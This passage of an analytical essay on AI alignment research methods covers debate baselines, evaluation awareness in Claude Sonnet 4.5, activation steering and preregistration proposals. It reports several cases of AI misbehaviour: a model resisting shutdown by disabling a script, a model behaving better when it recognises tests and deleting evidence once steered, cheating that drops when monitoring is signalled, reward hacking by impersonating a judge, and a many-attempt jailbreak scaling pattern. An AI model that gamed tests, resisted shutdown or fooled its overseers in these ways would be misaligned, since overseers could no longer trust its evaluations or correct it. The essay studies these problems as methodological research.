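- Consultancy replaces the two debaters with one adviser, who argues for a single answer.
- Direct access gives the judge the material that settles the question, such as the article that a reading question is about.

The judge alone is a floor, because a debate that doesn't improve on the judge's own ability is useless for oversight. Direct access is closer to a ceiling.

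Consultancy is harder to place, because the name covers different experiments. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter makes the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser defends the answer it would have given anyway. Suppose a judge accepts the adviser's answer 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. With an assigned adviser, the judge's accuracy is

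$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 50\%.$$

If the adviser chooses its own answer and is right on 84% of questions, the same gullible judge scores

$$0.84 \times 0.8 + 0.16 \times 0.2 \approx 70\%.$$

A debate that brought this judge to 65% would beat the first adviser by 15 points and lose to the second by 5.

### Nine tasks and four AI judges

The 84% comes from *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which compared debate with three of the four baselines. The study used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, each posed as a choice between two answers. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. In five others, which included mathematics and logic, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The ninth used images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges were four models ranging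 from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task. On the reading tasks, every judge except Gemma 7B also did better with debate than alone, but judges did better still when they could read the article. On the five tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, results varied by judge. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better alone than with debate, GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).

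Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. The argument is reasonable and fits their aim of studying weak judges. But they made it while interpreting the results, so readers can't tell whether they would have set aside Gemini 1.5 Pro if its results had favoured debate.

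They did not name a primary comparison in their methods, mention a registered plan, or say that they had fixed the number of questions beforehand. If two methods both score about 70% and their errors are unrelated, 128 questions per task give a 95% interval of about 11 points either side of the difference. Pooling the five tasks narrows it to about 5 points. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest benefit over the judge alone.

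They called assigned consultancy a weak baseline. They wrote that a clear win over the judge alone would be strong evidence for debate, but they did not see one.

### People who had already made up their minds

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked whether debate helps people who already hold strong opinions. They surveyed 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each judge rated claims (for example, that cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones) as true or false before and after three rounds of argument from GPT-4o. The judges could not look up the sources the AI systems cited.

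Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions with assigned sides. Debate's advantage is 6.9 points measured against the judges' prior beliefs, 10.1 points measured against final accuracy in consultancy, or 8.3 points measured as the difference between the changes under debate and consultancy. The abstract leads with the 10-point figure.

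That figure is the least reliable of the three. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, using "performance metrics" that favoured thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. The debate judges had therefore been selected and had already practised the task. Comparing the same people before and after a debate avoids this problem, but nobody tested how much judges improve just from considering a claim a second time.

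The choice of baseline also explains a subgroup result in the study. Debate led consultancy by 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and by 4.7 among sceptics, but it raised accuracy by about the same amount in both groups (6.9 and 7.0 points). The leads differ mainly because consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. A test of whether debate's effect differed between the groups was not significant (p = 0.13).

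Rahman and colleagues do not mention registration when they describe their design and recruitment, and they chose the debate judges after seeing their work in consultancy. To study the effect of prior beliefs, they fitted separate models for the two conditions, one controlling for politics and the other for where people lived. They say they chose the second model partly by stepwise selection, in which the data help to decide which variables stay. Registering the analysis would have required them to name one set of controls or give the rule for choosing them.

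### A gain that began below chance

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on less familiar subjects, such as mirror-image biological molecules and black hole images. Participants chose between two statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant gain (p = 0.028). Among the 80 people in consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

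The debate group's score rose 16.3 points to 57.6%, but it started well below the 50% expected from guessing between two statements, so the gain is smaller against other baselines. The final score was 8.9 points above the consultancy group's, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. It also wasn't clearly better than guessing, since its 95% interval runs from about 47% to 67%.

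Debate still seems to have had some effect. Of the 23 people who changed their answer, 19 went from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. If people had just guessed again, about 10 of the 23 changes would have been from right to wrong, because 38 of the 92 had started with the right answer.

This team fixed more in advance than the other three. Before collecting data, they calculated that they needed at least 200 people across ten groups, and they analysed 507. They also named a primary measure, accuracy after the arguments. But their headline result is a change from before the arguments to after, while they based the sample size calculation on an interaction between the type of assistance and people's prior beliefs. When one belief group was too large, they deleted responses from it at random. This favours neither side, but a different draw could have moved a result as close to the cut-off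 as p = 0.028. They do not mention registering any of this in their methods.

The paper's title overstates the results for AI judges. When the models were not told what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, just short of statistical significance, and three other commercial models barely moved or rose slightly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly when the researchers instructed them to hold certain beliefs, half of them false. Without those instructions, most of the commercial models already knew the answers, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy.

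The two studies also got different results when they compared debate with consultancy. Rahman and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy for every kind of AI judge they tried, while Carro and colleagues found no difference with Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge they tested with both.

### When the baseline moves and debate does not

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies debate as a source of training rewards. One model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge labels it right or wrong. In training, that label would decide whether the first model earned a reward, but the researchers did not train any models. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores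 poorly.

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution and the judge asks no questions. Debate led by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. In the other two, the differences were 1.4 and −0.2 points. The critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers in the first three pairings and no better in the other two. They propose this advantage as a condition for debate to help, but call it a hypothesis because they derived it from the same five pairings.

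They then reran one successful pairing with a stronger judge, a simpler judge prompt, or both:

| Judge and prompt | Judge sees only the answer | Open consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller judge, original prompt | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Smaller judge, simpler prompt | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Larger judge, original prompt | 80.1 | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
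| Larger judge, simpler prompt | 78.8 | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

The score with debate varied by no more than a point and a half across the rows, while the score with consultancy rose by nearly 13 points. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased, which led the smaller judge to reject correct solutions when there was no critic. A team would have reported a 14-point lead for debate if it had tried only the first row, and no significant difference (p = 0.121) if it had tried only the last. Elasky and colleagues reported all four rows and recommended 7.3 as the better estimate for that pairing.

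They describe their roughly 30 comparisons as exploratory. The three large leads survive a correction for testing five pairings, but nothing in their methods suggests that they preregistered the pairings, prompt or tasks. They also chose their tasks after earlier disappointing results. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, judges had approved 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, which critics could exploit. They found at least one flaw in 57% of the problems, which makes their diagnosis credible, but they looked for flaws after debate had done badly.

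### Choosing the baseline afterwards

None of the four teams reported all four comparisons. Their results support these conclusions about debate:

| Study | Against the judge alone | Against the judge's prior belief | Against consultancy | Against direct access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Better if the judge can't see the source, otherwise mixed | Not reported | Better on every task | Worse |
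| Rahman and colleagues, people | Not reported | Better by 6.9 points | Better by 10.1 points, with selected judges | Not reported |
| Carro and colleagues, people | Not reported | Better by 16.3 points | Ahead by 8.9 points, within chance | Not reported |
| Carro and colleagues, AI judges | Not reported | Mixed | No clear difference with the one judge tested | Not reported |
| Elasky and colleagues | Better on three of five pairings | Not reported | Better on three of five pairings | Not reported |

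Carro and colleagues use the judge's prior belief as a substitute for testing the judge alone. This works fairly well for an AI model, which would probably give much the same answer if asked again, but less well for people, who may reconsider.

A researcher could truthfully summarise the first row as "debate beats the alternative on every task", "debate barely helps" or "debate is worse than letting the judge read". Choosing one of these summaries after seeing the results, without saying so, would be drift in the comparison, even if the measure and threshold stayed the same.

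Chance accounts for only a small part of the risk in choosing a baseline after seeing the results. Suppose debate is no better than any of three baselines, and a researcher runs a one-sided test against each with groups of equal size. The probability that at least one test passes is about 12%, instead of the 5% for a single test. But some baselines are also easier to beat than others. A lead over a weak adviser is a real effect, so it will hold up in a larger sample and an exact replication, and neither will show that a stronger adviser would have closed the gap.

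### A primary comparison for debate

A team registering a debate experiment now could name open consultancy as its primary comparison and also require debate to beat the judge alone. Open consultancy is closest to what a developer would do without debate, which is to have a model give its answer and reasons and have a judge rate them. Assigned consultancy is a useful stress test for dishonest advice, but it exaggerates the benefit of debate when advisers usually believe what they argue.

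Debate should have to beat both comparison methods. If it is no better than one of them, the chance that it passes both tests is at most 5%, so the team needs no correction for running two. Requiring both wins takes a larger sample. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% with 90% power takes about 1,670 questions for each method, or fewer if every method gets the same questions and the judge tends to make the same mistakes across methods.

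The plan also has to settle in advance what Elasky and colleagues varied, by naming the judge model, giving the exact prompts and stating what the judge can see. The team should tune the consultancy prompt on separate questions, with as many attempts as the debate prompt gets. It can report two secondary comparisons, the judge's prior belief to show which answers changed and direct access to show how much room for improvement remained.

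### Why the field might wait

The argument against making this the standard for everyone is that developers would want to use debate during training, but all four studies tested models that had never trained on a judge's verdicts in a debate. Nobody knows which of the four comparisons best predicts whether debate will work in training.

The best evidence that training changes the results comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve competition-style maths problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward and the correct answers only to measure progress. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell, because it learned to fool the judge. 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text impersonating the judge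 or another participant.

When a critic also earned rewards for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% for the baseline, and mostly stayed there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and the baseline. An experiment on untrained models would probably have missed most of this benefit, because the baseline model learned to exploit the judge during training.

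Rebuttals are a second example. Elasky and colleagues found that letting the debaters reply to each other did not improve the judge's score, and the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect from extra rounds. In the training experiment, a rebuttal helped when the researchers weakened the judge, but not with the ordinary judge. If researchers had settled on judge accuracy in untrained models as the success criterion, they might have dropped rebuttals too early.

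Training experiments also have baseline problems. Kenton and colleagues pooled three baseline runs and compared them with four pooled debate runs that differed in word limit or prompt. They took each run at its best point, which they could find only because they had the correct answers. This probably favours the baseline, since a developer without the answers would not know when to stop and might train well past the peak. They added the word limits after early runs in which the critic won almost every time by writing at length. They give a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same question as independent. They mention no registration when describing their methods. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained on easier problems and found that accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge.

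Researchers can fix the comparison in each study without agreeing on a common standard. They could also test which baseline should be the standard. A team would choose several combinations of task and judge, such as the five that Elasky and colleagues used, and measure debate's lead over each baseline before any training. For each combination, it would then train one model with debate and one without, and see which lead best matched the gain from debate training. With so few combinations, one baseline could match best by chance, so the team should treat the result as exploratory and register that baseline for a test on new tasks and judges.

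## When the planned measure was the wrong one

Debate researchers can list the possible comparisons before an experiment starts, but researchers in other fields may not suspect that a measure is faulty until it produces a perfect score. This happened to Anthropic when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The episode is the best argument against fixing success criteria early.

### A score of zero

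Anthropic looks for misaligned behaviour partly with honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to do harm. In one, the model plays an assistant that has been leaking its company's techniques. It reads emails showing that a compliance scan could uncover the leak, and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, reports that the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 took a misaligned action on about 11% of 100 honeypot prompts, and Sonnet 4.5 on none.

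A much larger set of tests gave the same result. Anthropic gave each model about 52,000 prompts that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage a rival AI's research or frame a person for a serious crime. Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively on two of these prompts.

The transcripts were less reassuring, because in more than 80% of the honeypot runs Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the scenario seemed to be a test, a behaviour researchers call evaluation awareness. In its own scenarios, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model mentioned a test unprompted 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, put the rate of unambiguous references to being tested at 58%, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo saw no strategic deception, but could not rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised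 the tests.

One remedy is to discard the runs in which a model mentions a test and score the rest, but this fails if the model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's researchers had reason to suspect that it could. They had used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations early and late in training, and found that several features for fake, fictional or machine-generated text had grown stronger on the test scenarios.

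### Making the test seem real

The researchers then tried to suppress the awareness inside the model, using a method called activation steering. They ran the model on two prompts that differed in one idea, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference, $v$, is a direction that should represent "fictional rather than real". At every word of a honeypot, they replaced the model's activations $h$ with

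$$h' = h - \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $\alpha$ is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. Turner's team had made a similar subtraction when it edited the maze network to ignore the cheese.

Anthropic used 14 directions, four from pairs of prompts and ten from sparse autoencoder features. The effect differed between tests:

| Test | Unsteered runs that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
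|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 5% for most directions, 8–9% at most |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, every direction reduced how often the model mentioned a test. Ten random directions of the same size as the autoencoder features reduced mentions less and produced no misaligned actions, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the higher rates of misaligned actions.

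In the scenario about the leak, the unsteered model refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. With one direction suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that awareness of being tested can influence a model's behaviour without appearing in its output. But the steered model deleted the files without writing out its reasoning, which is unusual, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have weakened its reasoning.

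A direction might also partly represent "behave well" along with "this is a test", in which case removing it would directly cause bad behaviour. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because the prompts used to find the directions do not mention good or bad behaviour, but could not rule it out.

### Two accounts of the 8%

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's team, summarizes the case. Misalignment on the tests had fallen to 0%, but they were measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment, and steering revealed a rate of roughly 8%.

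Anthropic itself concludes, more cautiously, that awareness explains part of the improvement over earlier models, but not all of it. Steering had no effect on misaligned actions in the financial crimes test, and even the worst result on the honeypots was below Sonnet 4's 11%. The honeypot comparison is not quite fair, because Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 but not Sonnet 4, whose rate might also have risen. Anthropic found no evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its testers. Recognising a test may instead make a model's ethical principles more prominent.

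The 8% is also the highest of 14 results, and the researchers tuned the steering strength by trial and error. If every direction truly led to misaligned actions 4% of the time and the results were independent, the highest of 14 samples of 100 prompts would still be 8% or more about half the time. So the experiment is good evidence that the rate can rise above zero when awareness falls, but it does not show how often the model would misbehave in real use.

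Outside readers disagree about how much awareness mattered. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thezvi argues that awareness was not the main cause, because the model also improved in situations that it could easily meet in ordinary use and could not have recognised as tests. Alexa Pan, an AI safety researcher, concludes from the same evidence that awareness meaningfully affected how well the model appeared to behave.

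### Checking later models

Anthropic declined to publish full results for the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, from the suite that tempted models to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it no longer trusted the results to represent real behaviour, because the suite consisted of many variants of three basic scenarios and the model often wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic openly dropped a measure that would probably have made the model look good, which is the reverse of metric drift. It could still have published the numbers with a warning, as METR did with its unreliable trial.

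Suppressing evaluation awareness became a regular check, and the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on it. The Claude Opus 4.6 card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppression modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests, or that it may spot misuse partly by asking whether it is being tested, which would also work in real life. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

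Anthropic also developed a measure that does not depend on what the model writes. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness are connected to a specific choice it made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour. Without those estimates, readers cannot tell how far to discount the model's other scores.

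*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a much simpler outside test, which also began with a score that looked like success. Claude Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of the programming tasks in a new benchmark, and peralice at first wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem. On one task where the model did cheat, adding a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

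### A criterion the model would have met

Suppose that before testing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had registered the criterion that the model would pass if it misbehaved in fewer than 1% of runs. The 100 honeypots were too few to establish this, since a model with a true rate of almost 3% would have a 5% chance of passing all 100. About 300 would have been enough. But the larger suite appears to show that the model met the criterion, with two deceptive actions in 52,000 runs, or 0.004%.

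A team that registered that criterion, followed its plan exactly and reported everything would have concluded that the model passed. A larger sample would have made the wrong conclusion look more certain, especially since the 52,000 prompts were variations on a few scenarios. As with METR's measure of time per task, the definition stayed the same but what it measured changed. Anthropic suspects that the awareness came partly from expanding its safety training to cover behaviours similar to the ones in its tests.

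The researchers found the problem through work that nobody had planned as a test of the model. According to Google DeepMind, the steering experiment began when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they pushed the model towards treating the situation as real. Steering along several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not change its behavior, so the researchers had to keep experimenting to understand what was happening.

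### Why explore first?

Nanda's team recommends exploring before testing when the problem is new. In its terms, focused projects start from a known problem and a practical task that stands in for it, while exploratory projects start from curiosity. The team advises researchers on exploratory projects to set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then find a practical task that would show whether their insight is real. They may choose the task to fit the insight, which pre-registration is meant to prevent in confirmatory work.

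One example concerns models trained to reason at length before answering. Researchers compared such a model with its untrained version word by word. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model reconsiders an earlier step. The untrained version could also reconsider quite well if someone supplied the "Wait". The researchers therefore built a hybrid in which the untrained model wrote the text and the trained one only signalled when to go back. It recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance. They could not have pre-registered this test because they designed it around a pattern they found only by comparing the models.

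Unplanned analysis can also show that a model's bad score doesn't reflect misalignment. Nanda's team studied an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. Under a pre-registered count of prevented shutdowns, this would have counted as misalignment, but the model's written reasoning showed that it could not reconcile the instruction to finish the problems with the instruction to allow shutdown. Once the researchers added that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, although another group later found that some coding models still occasionally resisted.

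*Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, by Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, advises researchers to reduce their uncertainty as fast as possible. It recommends trying an idea with 10 to 100 messages in a chat window before building anything, and keeping frequent experiments under about 16 hours so that researchers can run one overnight and redesign it in the morning. Writing and filing a plan for each experiment would slow this work considerably, and most of the plans would be obsolete within a day.

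Perez also describes a pattern that appeared only after his team changed its measure. The team was studying a way of breaking a model's safeguards by trying many variations of a forbidden request. Suppose the success rate is 10% after one attempt, 32% after ten, 56% after a hundred and 75% after a thousand. The negative logarithm of the rate halves with each tenfold increase in attempts, from 2.30 to 1.15, 0.58 and 0.29, though the rates themselves look irregular. The team can then predict a success rate of about 87% after ten thousand attempts. Planning to measure the plain success rate would have been reasonable, but researchers who analyzed only that rate would have missed the pattern.

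A reader commenting on the DeepMind post goes further, arguing that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Google DeepMind replies in its appendix that some of the field should work this way, but that too many researchers already do.

Researchers have the most reason to measure many things at once when they do not know which concepts matter. Suppose a team could take 40 different measurements of a model, four of which would reveal a real effect, and each test detects a real effect 80% of the time. If the team registers one measurement at random, it has an 8% chance of finding a real effect. If it tries all 40 at the usual 5% significance level, it will flag about three real effects and two false ones. Retesting those five on new data leaves, on average, 2.6 real effects and 0.1 false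 ones.

### What a plan could have included

The main reply to the argument is that a registered study can still include exploratory analysis, as long as it is labelled. Perez's team could have registered the plain success rate and reported the logarithm as exploratory. The Sonnet 4.5 system card came close to this without a registration by reporting the original scores first and then the steering experiments.

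A plan can also name checks on whether its measure is valid, as the unlearning plan did with its controls. Anthropic could have listed several of these before it tested Sonnet 4.5:

| Check | Could Anthropic have planned it? | Result for Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Count the runs that mention a test, and reject the score above 10% | Yes | Rejects the honeypots and research sabotage |
| Read a random sample of transcripts with good behaviour | Yes | Very likely to find mentions of a test |
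| Use scenarios unlike those in training | Yes | Excludes the honeypots |
| Tell the model that it is in a test and compare | Yes | Uninformative, because the rate was already zero |
| Suppress specific internal features | Only in outline | Some misaligned actions on the honeypots |

The first check would have been enough to reject the honeypot score, and Anthropic's automated auditing tool already counted remarks about being in a test. The second is useful because researchers don't need to know what they are looking for. The model mentioned being tested so often in the honeypots that ten transcripts would almost certainly have included a mention. In the financial crimes test, where the rate was 10%, researchers would have needed to read about 30 for a good chance of finding one. Reading can still mislead, though. When peralice skimmed the runs that a grader had flagged as cheating, the model's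 explanations were so plausible that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

A team writing a plan in 2023 could reasonably have left out evaluation awareness. Google DeepMind says that researchers had theorised about it for years but had hardly observed it before 2025, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gives a similar date in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. By September 2025, leaving it out would have been hard to defend.

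Even a good list would only have told Anthropic that its score was unreliable, not whether Sonnet 4.5 was better behaved than Sonnet 4 once awareness was reduced. To answer that, the researchers needed directions they found by examining Sonnet 4.5, including four features that had grown stronger during its training. They could have planned in advance to suppress awareness and compare the result with random directions, but they could not have specified which directions to use or how strongly to apply them.

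A list based on this episode will also miss the next version of the problem. Counting mentions of a test works only if models keep writing them. OpenAI recommends tracking how models reason about oversight throughout training, partly because that reasoning may stop being readable. Anthropic could add the internal measure it developed afterwards to its plans for later models, but those plans would still not cover faults that nobody has thought of.

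Researchers could still confirm the steering result in a planned test. Anthropic tuned the steering strength to "maximize observable effects" without garbling the model's output, but it does not specify whether those effects included misaligned actions. Google DeepMind advises tuning only for how well steering suppresses awareness, not for the misalignment rate. In a registered study, researchers could choose one direction and strength this way on one set of prompts, then count misaligned actions on new prompts. They could use random directions as a control and steer Sonnet 4 by the same procedure.

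The study would also need models that the researchers already know are, or are not, hiding misbehaviour. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently in evaluations, and steering such a model should make it show the behaviour it hides. The researchers should then steer a model that has nothing to hide. If that model also starts to misbehave, the steering direction is creating misalignment rather than revealing it.

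## Proposals to register AI experiments

McCann, Sion, Merin and Mahale all chose to fix their criteria in advance. Several groups have proposed making this routine, mostly for machine learning in general. The most detailed proposal is a paper Vaccaro presented in 2026 at ICML, one of the field's main conferences.

### Reviewing papers without results

After a small trial in computer vision, organisers at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, held workshops in 2020 and 2021 for papers that had no results yet. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* explains that researchers submitted a protocol and ran the experiments only after reviewers had accepted it. Reviewers had no scores to compare, so they judged the argument for the idea and the design of the test. The organisers called this pre-registration, although Hofman and colleagues point out that other fields call it a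 registered report. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* explains that the 2021 event was held because researchers who are rewarded for beating the previous best score leave out their failures, which other groups then waste time repeating.

PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists 23 papers on topics such as video generation and estimating the pose of a hand. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues (2022) wrote the preface to a second volume, from the 2021 workshop. Hofman and colleagues, writing in December 2023, mention no later ones.

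Gundersen, a computer scientist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, looked for registered reports in AI journals in 2021. Of the 20 top-ranked journals, 18 encouraged authors to share code and data, but none offered registered reports. He also searched *Royal Society Open Science*, which publishes registered reports in other fields, and found none on AI. He then tried to build a case against the format and could not. For example, he had earlier found that 81% of papers at the top AI conferences were experimental, which counters the objection that AI research is mostly theoretical and has nothing to register.

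He did find practical obstacles at the annual conferences where AI researchers mainly publish. These have one deadline and one round of review, while a registered report needs two rounds with the experiment in between. If a team's plan were accepted but the team didn't finish the experiment, the conference would have to publish a plan with no results. He concluded that journals should offer the format, and ended by asking where anyone could submit AI's first registered report. *Nature* has been one possible venue since June 2026.

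### The debate in language processing

Researchers in natural language processing have debated registration in more detail. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned the practice. They drafted questions for each type of paper. Before an error analysis, in which researchers read through a system's mistakes, the researchers would state which errors they expect, how they will choose the outputs to read and how many people will judge them. Alignment researchers who read transcripts for signs of misbehaviour could answer the same questions in advance.

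Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, replied with a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The sceptic argues that language researchers keep reusing the same public datasets, but a plan is most convincing if nobody has seen the data, so each dataset could support only one registered study. The defender answers that this would push researchers to build new test sets, which the field needs anyway.

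The sceptic also argues that negative results are harder to establish than positive ones, because one setting is enough to show that a technique can help, but showing that it cannot help would require trying every setting. This is true of broad claims about a technique, but it matters less for specific ones. For example, one fair test can refute the claim that a particular detector catches 90% of planted faults.

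Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring registration only where a wrong result would be dangerous, as in medical or legal decision systems. Elsewhere, they think, mistakes do little harm and other researchers soon correct them. Reviewers could reject a confirmatory paper in a high-risk area for lacking registration. By this standard, much alignment research should be registered, because a developer who wrongly believes that an oversight method works may rely on it with a powerful model. Søgaard and colleagues would have ethics reviewers decide which papers carry a high risk, but these reviewers already find such decisions hard.

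Hofman and colleagues designed a preregistration form for predictive modeling and watched people use it. The form has two parts because researchers usually have to try several models before they can name the final one. Researchers complete the first part before training any model, and describe the question, the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the rival methods. They complete the second part after choosing a model and before opening the test set. In it they record how they trained the model, whether they have already seen the test data, and anything they have changed since the first part.

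Six doctoral students tried the registration form and had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. In the first part, several listed options instead of committing to choices until the researchers reminded them to commit. Five saw benefits, and four said registration would curb the machine learning version of p-hacking. All six saw obstacles, including the time it takes, and two wanted to be able to update a registration later, which would defeat its purpose. The exercise was too small to show whether registration makes results more reliable, but it suggests that researchers need training as well as a form.

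### Thirty-one choices

Vaccaro proposes registering behavioural experiments on AI systems, which resemble psychology experiments with a model in place of the volunteer. Many safety tests take this form, including the honeypots that Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Her list of the choices an experimenter can make has 31 entries in seven groups. Some are familiar from psychology, such as which statistical test to use or which outliers to exclude. Others arise only with AI, such as whether the model remembers earlier trials, which tools it can use, how many of its failed responses to retry and how much text it may write before a cut-off. Giving one condition more room to reason than another may produce the difference the experimenter expected. Prompts are a particular problem. Psychologists usually settle their materials before the first volunteer arrives, but people who experiment on models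 tend to reword a prompt after reading the answers, so the pilot becomes part of the experiment.

The anchoring demonstration combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 versions. The usual index of anchoring is the difference between two groups' typical estimates divided by the difference between the anchors they saw. If one group sees 100 and estimates 130, and another sees 200 and estimates 170, the index is 40/100, or 0.4. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. In Vaccaro's versions, the index ranged from below zero, where estimates move away from the anchor, to above 1.

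She points out that a researcher could pick versions from this set and report consistent anchoring in three models from different companies, which would sound like a robustness check. If each of the three model families supplied three models, there would be 27 ways to choose one from each. The choices of system prompt, anchor distance, presentation and outlier rule give another 54 combinations, so the researcher could write 1,458 different papers, even without counting the choice of questions.

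The demonstration does not show that anchoring in language models is an illusion, and Vaccaro does not claim that it does. Some of the spread may come from real differences among the nine models. Of the six choices, only the outlier rule changes the analysis without changing the data. A researcher who registered one model and one prompt would get a sound answer about that pair, and would be wrong only if they presented it as a result about language models in general.

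### The template, field by field

The template that Vaccaro proposes asks for the following, among other things:

| Field | What the researcher registers | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Exact version, date of access, and the checkpoint for models with public weights | Switching versions after a disappointing result |
| Settings | Randomness settings, text limits, time limits and number of retries | Rerunning until the answers look right |
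| Prompts | The full text, word for word, with any examples and system message | Rewording to bring out the expected behaviour |
| Pilot history | How many prompts and which models the researcher tried, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis | Presenting a selected prompt as the only one |
| Main analysis | Primary outcome, statistical test and decision rule | Outcome switching |
| Judge model | Its version and prompt, and what happens when judges disagree or refuse | Choosing the judge that gives the better score |
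| Exclusions | What to do with refused, garbled or blocked answers | Dropping inconvenient answers |
| Variations | Every model, prompt and setting in a robustness check, all of which the researcher must report | Reporting only the versions that worked |
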